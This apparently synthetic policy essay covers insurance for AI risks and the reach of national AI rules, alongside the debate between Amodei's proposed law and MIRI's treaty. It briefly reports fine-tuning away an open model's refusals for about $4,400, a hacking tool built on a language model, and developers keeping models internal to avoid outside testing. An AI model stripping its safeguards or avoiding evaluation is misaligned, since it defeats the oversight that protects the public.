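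Nuclear liability insurance did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Their specialist company, American Nuclear Insurers, employs engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what the inspectors find. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without this insurance.

After Three Mile Island, plant owners realised that one bad operator could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to join the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout regards this as unusually effective self-regulation. But federal regulators tightened their rules in the same period, so any safety gains can't be credited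 to insurance alone. The institute has also relied on the regulators' power. It once forced out a plant owner's senior executives by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Evidence from underground fuel tanks is less dramatic but isolates the effect of insurance better. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Yin, Kunreuther and White studied what happened when Michigan stopped paying for leaks from a public fund and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Unlike the fund, private insurers charged owners according to their risk, which gave owners a reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. They estimated that the switch cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. This is a clear success for pricing by risk, but the study compares private insurance with a badly designed public fund, so it doesn't show that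 insured owners have fewer leaks than owners who pay the full cost themselves.

Harvard's teaching hospitals, which shared an insurer, adopted standards in the mid-1980s for monitoring patients under anaesthetic. Eichhorn (1989) counted ten serious accidents in about 757,000 operations on relatively healthy patients before the standards, and one accident in 244,000 operations afterwards. At the old rate, there would have been about three accidents in the later period. The monitoring very likely helped, but the difference between three accidents and one could be due to chance.

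Research on drivers is mixed. Trout cites one study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, and another that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Insurance seems to reduce harm when the insurer can see what its customers do and charge them accordingly. An AI developer's safety practices are much harder to judge than something like the age of a fuel tank, which is easy to check.

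### AI exclusions and silent policies

Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions apply to commercial general liability policies, which most businesses buy in case they injure somebody or damage property.

Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three AI exclusions and quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them. The first and broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as libel that arise out of generative AI. The second removes cover only for the libel-type harms. The third applies to cover for products and completed work. If a hardware shop's chatbot told a customer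 to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured him, the shop would have to pay him itself under the first exclusion, but the second would leave the injury covered.

The number of policies that contain these exclusions is harder to establish. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but adds that some have not used them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. That figure is a share of requests, not of businesses that have lost cover.

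*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". A silent policy may well pay for an accident involving AI, and Trout notes that courts tend to favour the customer when wording is ambiguous, but the customer may have to go to court to find out. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to "silent cyber" 20 years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never factored into their prices. They responded by excluding those losses and then sold separate cyber policies.

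The new exclusions could cause just as many disputes. If an employee uses a chatbot to draft safety instructions and then adds a mistake of her own, it isn't obvious that the resulting injury arose out of AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He also said that there had been very few claims so far. Insurers are therefore withdrawing mainly because they fear future losses.

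Frontier developers don't publish their insurance policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle large lawsuits. Even $300 million is less than 2% of the $20 billion of cover that Trout thinks a company might be able to buy. Standard policies also exclude most of the disasters that worry him, including the failure of power grids and other critical infrastructure.

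### What an exclusion does to care and compensation

An exclusion can lead to better oversight. If the hardware shop learns that its ordinary policy no longer covers the chatbot, it may look for a separate AI policy. The new insurer can ask for an independent test before it issues the policy, and the shop will then prefer a chatbot that has already passed one. Large customers can speed this up by refusing to deal with uninsured suppliers. Cyber insurance grew roughly this way.

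The shop may also carry on without cover. If the customer's injuries cost $2 million and the shop has $400,000, he recovers at most a fifth of his losses, and the shop's other customers are no better protected than before. CSIS argues that many businesses treat an uninsurable activity as if it were illegal, and describes the insurance industry as "regulating by withdrawal". Some businesses will give up their chatbots, but Phillips cites a survey in which 88% of organisations were using AI regularly, so exclusions have evidently not stopped many businesses so far.

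An exclusion could make a large hospital with plenty of assets more careful, because the hospital would have to pay for its agent's mistakes itself and would have more reason to check the agent's work. A small clinic that would go bankrupt after the first serious claim has much less reason to change. Exclusions therefore do the most harm among companies that can't afford to compensate their victims, and compulsory insurance makes the most sense for those companies.

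### Two kinds of insurance mandate

Trout doesn't expect the market to provide cover for AI catastrophes without a law. He compares two forms that such a law could take.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
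| Exclusions | Insurers may add them | None for the named risks |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only financially strong insurers, and none that a single developer owns |

Trout thinks the first law would achieve little. Insurers would compete to sell small policies, do little to study each customer and learn the right price from later claims. The largest developers would use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. A captive has no reason to challenge its owner's optimism, and the premium stays within the group.

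Under the second law, a single claim could cost $2 billion, so the insurer could not afford to wait for claims and would have to study in advance how a disaster might happen. But insurers told Trout that even a few hundred million dollars of this cover would cost about 6% to 10% of the limit each year, while cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He also expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At 10%, a developer would pay $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. The largest developers could afford that, but a newcomer might not, so Trout suggests that smaller companies could carry less cover.

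Some harms are too large for any insurance mandate to cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, neither the developer nor its insurer would lose more if the disaster were worse. The essay instead proposes punitive damages, which courts could impose after smaller accidents that a developer can afford to pay for, as a charge for the larger disaster it had risked.

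### An insurer that developers own together

If ordinary insurers won't sell the cover, Trout would encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. The developers would elect its board, lend it engineers and get back any surplus. If they failed to agree, the government could threaten to make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

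A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have expertise that ordinary insurers lack, and its members would have a reason to stop each other from taking reckless risks. But it would have very few members. Suppose five developers each carry $2 billion of cover, and each has a 1% chance a year of a loss that uses all of it. If they paid only their expected losses, the mutual would collect $100 million a year, and one disaster would cost it 20 years of premiums. If each developer instead paid 10% of its cover a year, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year and could recover in two years, but it would still need outside capital or a government guarantee in case a disaster came before it had built up enough reserves.

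The nuclear precedent is also an imperfect match for AI. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, while Trout's mutual would pay outsiders. Members have an interest in protecting their own reactors, but they might agree to police each other less strictly when the harm would fall on outsiders. Electricity companies were also often local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers, whereas frontier developers compete directly and guard their methods.

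Trout also warns that a single insurer might prefer that nobody adopt a better safeguard. Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so if one customer adopted the safeguard, it would raise the standard for all the insurer's other customers. He therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

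### Pricing, lobbying and displaced regulation

Schwarcz and Wolff's objection about prices also applies to a mutual, since its engineers would not have a record of past catastrophes either. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on how widely a developer's models are used, would make rapid expansion more expensive. This effect seems too weak to matter much at the frontier, since a $200 million premium would be only 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue. The insurer would have to rely mostly on conditions, such as refusing cover until a developer adopts a particular safeguard, which would require knowing which safeguards work.

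Past catastrophes give some support to both sides. Life insurers had long modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business-interruption insurers had not realised how exposed they were, and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought about, even with poor data, but not one they have overlooked. He would require the new insurer to search systematically for unfamiliar threats.

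Critics also fear that insurers would lobby to limit what developers owe their victims. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. Insurers have also sometimes pushed for stricter rules, such as compulsory airbags. These replies are reasonable, but a mutual would represent the developers, who have more money and political influence than most insurance customers.

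The most serious objection is that governments might leave the problem to insurers and never build their own expertise. This happened with cybersecurity. The law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks came ten years after the 2012 meeting, and Schwarcz and Wolff believe that officials lost those years waiting for insurers to collect the data. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests for AI now. Trout accepts the danger but argues that private and public oversight can strengthen each other, as they did in nuclear power. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring developers, in one law, to buy cover and to report accidents to a public body. Officials would then have the data even if insurers made poor use of it.

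## How far national tools reach foreign developers, open models and rivals

A legislature can make developers buy insurance and report accidents only if it has power over them, and many AI models come from abroad. Supporters of national tools reply that the leading developers are few and work in a handful of countries, so a few governments can reach nearly all of them. They add that developers need customers in large markets and will accept those markets' conditions. Supporters also expect a rule made in one market to improve products in the others, because meeting one strict standard everywhere is cheaper than keeping a different version of a model for each country. And they argue that obeying the rules doesn't slow a developer so much that a rival who ignores them takes the lead.

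If all these claims are true, a few large markets can achieve much of what a treaty would. If only the last claim is false, the rules will work at first, but developers who obey them will gradually fall behind those who don't.

### Few developers, but not all in one country

The leading American developers are few enough that their chiefs sat around one White House table with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A group this small can reach an agreement quickly, but the agreement may not cover much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

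China has the other large group of developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. American and European law constrains them much less, partly because they publish the weights of many of their models, which anyone can then download and run. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls these "open models" and notes that some developers also release the code and training data.

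### Models with no seller to bind

On 20 November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built the main model in its coding product, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only because an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

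Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use because one downloaded copy might answer 80,000 messages a day or none.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. This undermines the claim that developers need large markets. A developer loses no revenue when a customer who pays nothing leaves, so that customer can't obtain an audit by threatening to leave. The EU AI Act applies to a foreign developer that supplies a model in Europe for free, but a company with no European income or property has little reason to pay a fine, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

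The House chairs write that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Chinese developers come to rely on income from these agreements, foreign buyers will gain some of the influence they now lack.

National tools can still reach the companies that use open models. If a hospital's supplier builds its agent on Qwen, the hospital can demand an independent test of the agent, and its insurer can charge more if there isn't one. Open models are easier to test in one respect, because testers can download the weights and examine the internals without the developer's permission. They could do this with Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that British and American testers assessed in July. They still can't read the developer's training logs or incident reports. If they find a dangerous flaw, they can warn users, but nobody can make every user install a corrected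 version.

Purchase conditions and insurance premiums don't restrain criminals, who can download a model without signing a contract or buying insurance. The House chairs report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They also cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Defenders can only use test results to learn what to expect from such users and prepare for it.

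### The proposed purchasing ban

One of the chairs' 12 recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security already banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems in October, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The proposal would extend that ban to all Chinese developers and to the agencies' contractors.

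The ban would be hard to enforce because users can rename and modify a model before passing it on. A contractor that bought Cursor might not have known that it was using a Moonshot model. The chairs therefore also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would probably do more for oversight than the ban, because a hospital that knows which model its agent uses can look up that model's test results, wherever the developer is based. Neither the ban nor GSA's rules on foreign AI would help the hospital find out whether the American replacement is any safer.

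The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress was warned about in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. A model is often easier to replace than a radio mast, but it is harder to find. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model could take six months but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

An American ban would also leave demand in other countries intact. Roland Busch, chief executive of the German company Siemens, sees "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open models to train the company's own, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

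### How far behind the open models are

The gap between open and closed models shows roughly how long a national rule can keep a new capability out of general circulation. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's benchmark score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

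Other estimates are longer. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the Select Committee, cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Mozilla put the gap at four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against judging models from every period by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was written. Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their lead may be longer than 93 days.

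Hacking ability is a more direct measure. In April Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept that level of skill from the public for about five months, after which anyone with the right hardware could run a model with similar abilities. Hospitals and banks could patch many vulnerabilities in that time if someone told them which ones to fix.

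### Whether one market's rules spread to others

*The Brussels Effect*, by the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), is the best-known account of how one market's rules become global. It argues that the European Union can regulate companies worldwide without anyone's agreement when certain conditions hold. The market must be large, and its government must be both able to enforce strict rules and willing to write them. The rules must target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than investors' money. Finally, companies must find it cheaper to behave the same way everywhere than to treat Europe separately.

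In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea of the Brussels effect to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules. They tentatively expected both effects for parts of the Act.

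Bradford's last condition fits some AI rules much better than others. A developer trains a large model once, at enormous expense, and won't train a second one to avoid European requirements. If Europe requires a risk assessment before release or better protection of the weights, customers everywhere benefit. But a developer can switch a feature or filter on in France and off in Brazil at almost no cost, so rules about those may affect only users in Europe.

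In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was among the first signatories.

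The signatures on the code show that most leading Western developers want to stay in the European market, but they are weaker evidence that Europe changed what those developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Act took effect, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu, promised to publish one. The code may mostly record what the more careful companies were already doing. That would still be useful, because a company can drop a voluntary practice more easily than a legal duty. The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so nobody has yet seen how they behave when compliance is expensive.

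A developer can also treat Europe separately, as Meta has done, so a strict rule can drive a product out of a market instead of improving it. Meta's licence for the Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gives no rights to companies based in the EU, although Europeans may use products that others build with the models. Meta had earlier blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment for a similar decision, and data protection law was probably a bigger concern than the AI Act.

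Some critics object to the Brussels effect even when it works. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that Europe uses access to its market to impose rules on people who had no part in writing them, with little regard for local conditions. This is a reasonable complaint about legitimacy. Kenyans can't vote in European elections, and a rule designed for German hospitals may not suit a Kenyan clinic. A treaty would at least need Kenya's consent, though Kenya might have very little influence over the terms if Washington and Beijing negotiated them between themselves.

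### Models that nobody buys

Market tools depend on customers to set conditions or ask whether a model is insured, so they miss a model that a developer uses only inside the company. The AI Act's preamble also says that the Act's duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights.

This gap matters more now that AI does a growing share of AI research. Suppose a developer finishes a powerful model in January and, to avoid outside testing, doesn't sell it. The company can still use it to design the next model, so by the time customers see anything, the company's models may be a generation ahead of what outsiders have tested. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR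 found most informative. If Anthropic withholds this much from an evaluator it invited in, outsiders will see even less at developers that don't invite evaluators.

A statute can close the gap at home because it can bind a company wherever its models are used. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would have verifiers assess the largest developers' in-house models, but it would not cover in-house models in Shenzhen.

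Whether developers that follow the rules lose their lead depends mostly on how long the rules delay them. Audit fees hardly matter, since a $1 million audit is 0.002% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion a year. The US government's voluntary testing period lasts up to 30 days, about a third of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured, but the real delay may be close to zero if testing takes place while the developer is still finishing the product. A developer that must wait three months before every major step could lose most of its public lead if its foreign rivals don't have to wait.

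Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible among companies that compete for the same few thousand researchers. It seems much weaker between companies in San Francisco and Beijing, because fewer people choose between them.

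### Amodei's law and MIRI's treaty

Amodei published that essay on 30 November to propose American legislation on frontier AI. The proposal has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

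Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He thinks American law can slow American companies but can't make China slow down, so he doesn't expect a domestic law to be enough. In an earlier essay, he called for coordinating with China on safety while continuing to limit its access to advanced chips.

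The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, wants a binding agreement instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) aim to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. They argue that a licensing authority wouldn't solve the problem, because regulators don't know how to make such a system safe either.

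The proposed treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Illinois's audit law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Countries would find existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise make the limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could reproduce a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

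| | Amodei's proposal | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Frontier developers under American law | All member states, with pressure on the rest |
| Frontier training | Continues more slowly, with tests | Stops above 10²⁴ operations |
| How outsiders check | Audits and embedded evaluators | Chip inspections, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers |
| What national action can't do | Slow down China | Prevent superintelligence anywhere |
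| Main obstacle | Congress and the White House | Too little concern in Washington and Beijing |

Both sides accept that the United States can't solve the problem alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would take around six months to catch up. Raschka's figures suggest that it might now take less time, although American developers' private models could make up some of the difference. The figures also pose a problem for Amodei's proposal, because a 90-day wait is almost as long as the 93-day gap. If every new generation had to wait and China didn't slow down, the American lead could disappear quickly. His proposal therefore depends more on chip controls or Chinese cooperation than the phrase "domestic legislation" suggests.

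The main disagreement is about whether careful developers can make very powerful AI safe while they are building it. If they can, slowing down and testing more is a sensible policy, and a treaty that halts progress for decades would give up medical and scientific advances for little benefit. If they can't, better audits will record the growing danger but won't prevent a disaster. Nobody has evidence that settles this. Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer, since Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking of closed models on 3 December.

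Neither plan has much political support. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that even the incoming Democratic Congress may face resistance from the White House. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and that the treaty would give up America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and no state has adopted it.

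A treaty wouldn't recall Zhipu's model either. Scher and colleagues focus on training and warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control who runs it, which is much more intrusive. A model with dangerous hacking abilities may already exist.

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits later. Amodei's embedded evaluators and the US–China incident hotline could both be early steps, so the two camps could support some of the same measures next year even though they disagree about what should follow.

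### Cooperation without a treaty

In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, the EU and five other members set up an international network of national testing institutes, without China. Members have run joint tests, including one of how models behave in different languages. Joint testing helps because an agent that handles English letters well may miss an allergy mentioned in a Korean one, and few countries have the staff to test every language themselves.

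Such cooperation depends on what each government allows its institute to share. Conner asked whether the secret American framework limits sharing with foreign governments, and that question is still open. In a lawsuit over the framework, the administration has withheld all 60 pages of records it found, including a seven-page version dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny.

Countries could also accept each other's audits. If five countries each required a six-month audit of the same model, five teams of scarce experts would repeat much of the same work. Instead, one team could examine the model and send its report to all five. But developers might choose the country with the most lenient auditors, as companies already do with auditors at home. Aviation authorities have long relied on each other's safety certificates, but after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, European officials did their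 own review before letting the plane fly again. AI regulators could likewise normally accept a foreign report but keep the right to repeat some of the tests. They would first need common standards, which auditors still lack.

Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, could also spread requirements across borders, because a few large ones do business in dozens of countries. If one of them refused to back any AI insurance policy without an independent test, insurers in many of those countries might start asking for the same test. Lloyd's of London did something similar for cyber insurance when it required policies sold through its market from March 2023 to exclude certain state-backed attacks.

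In that precedent, however, Lloyd's used its reach to remove cover, not to demand better security. Reinsurers could likewise exclude AI worldwide if they fear a single fault in a widely used model. They also have no influence over a developer that buys no insurance, or over someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.
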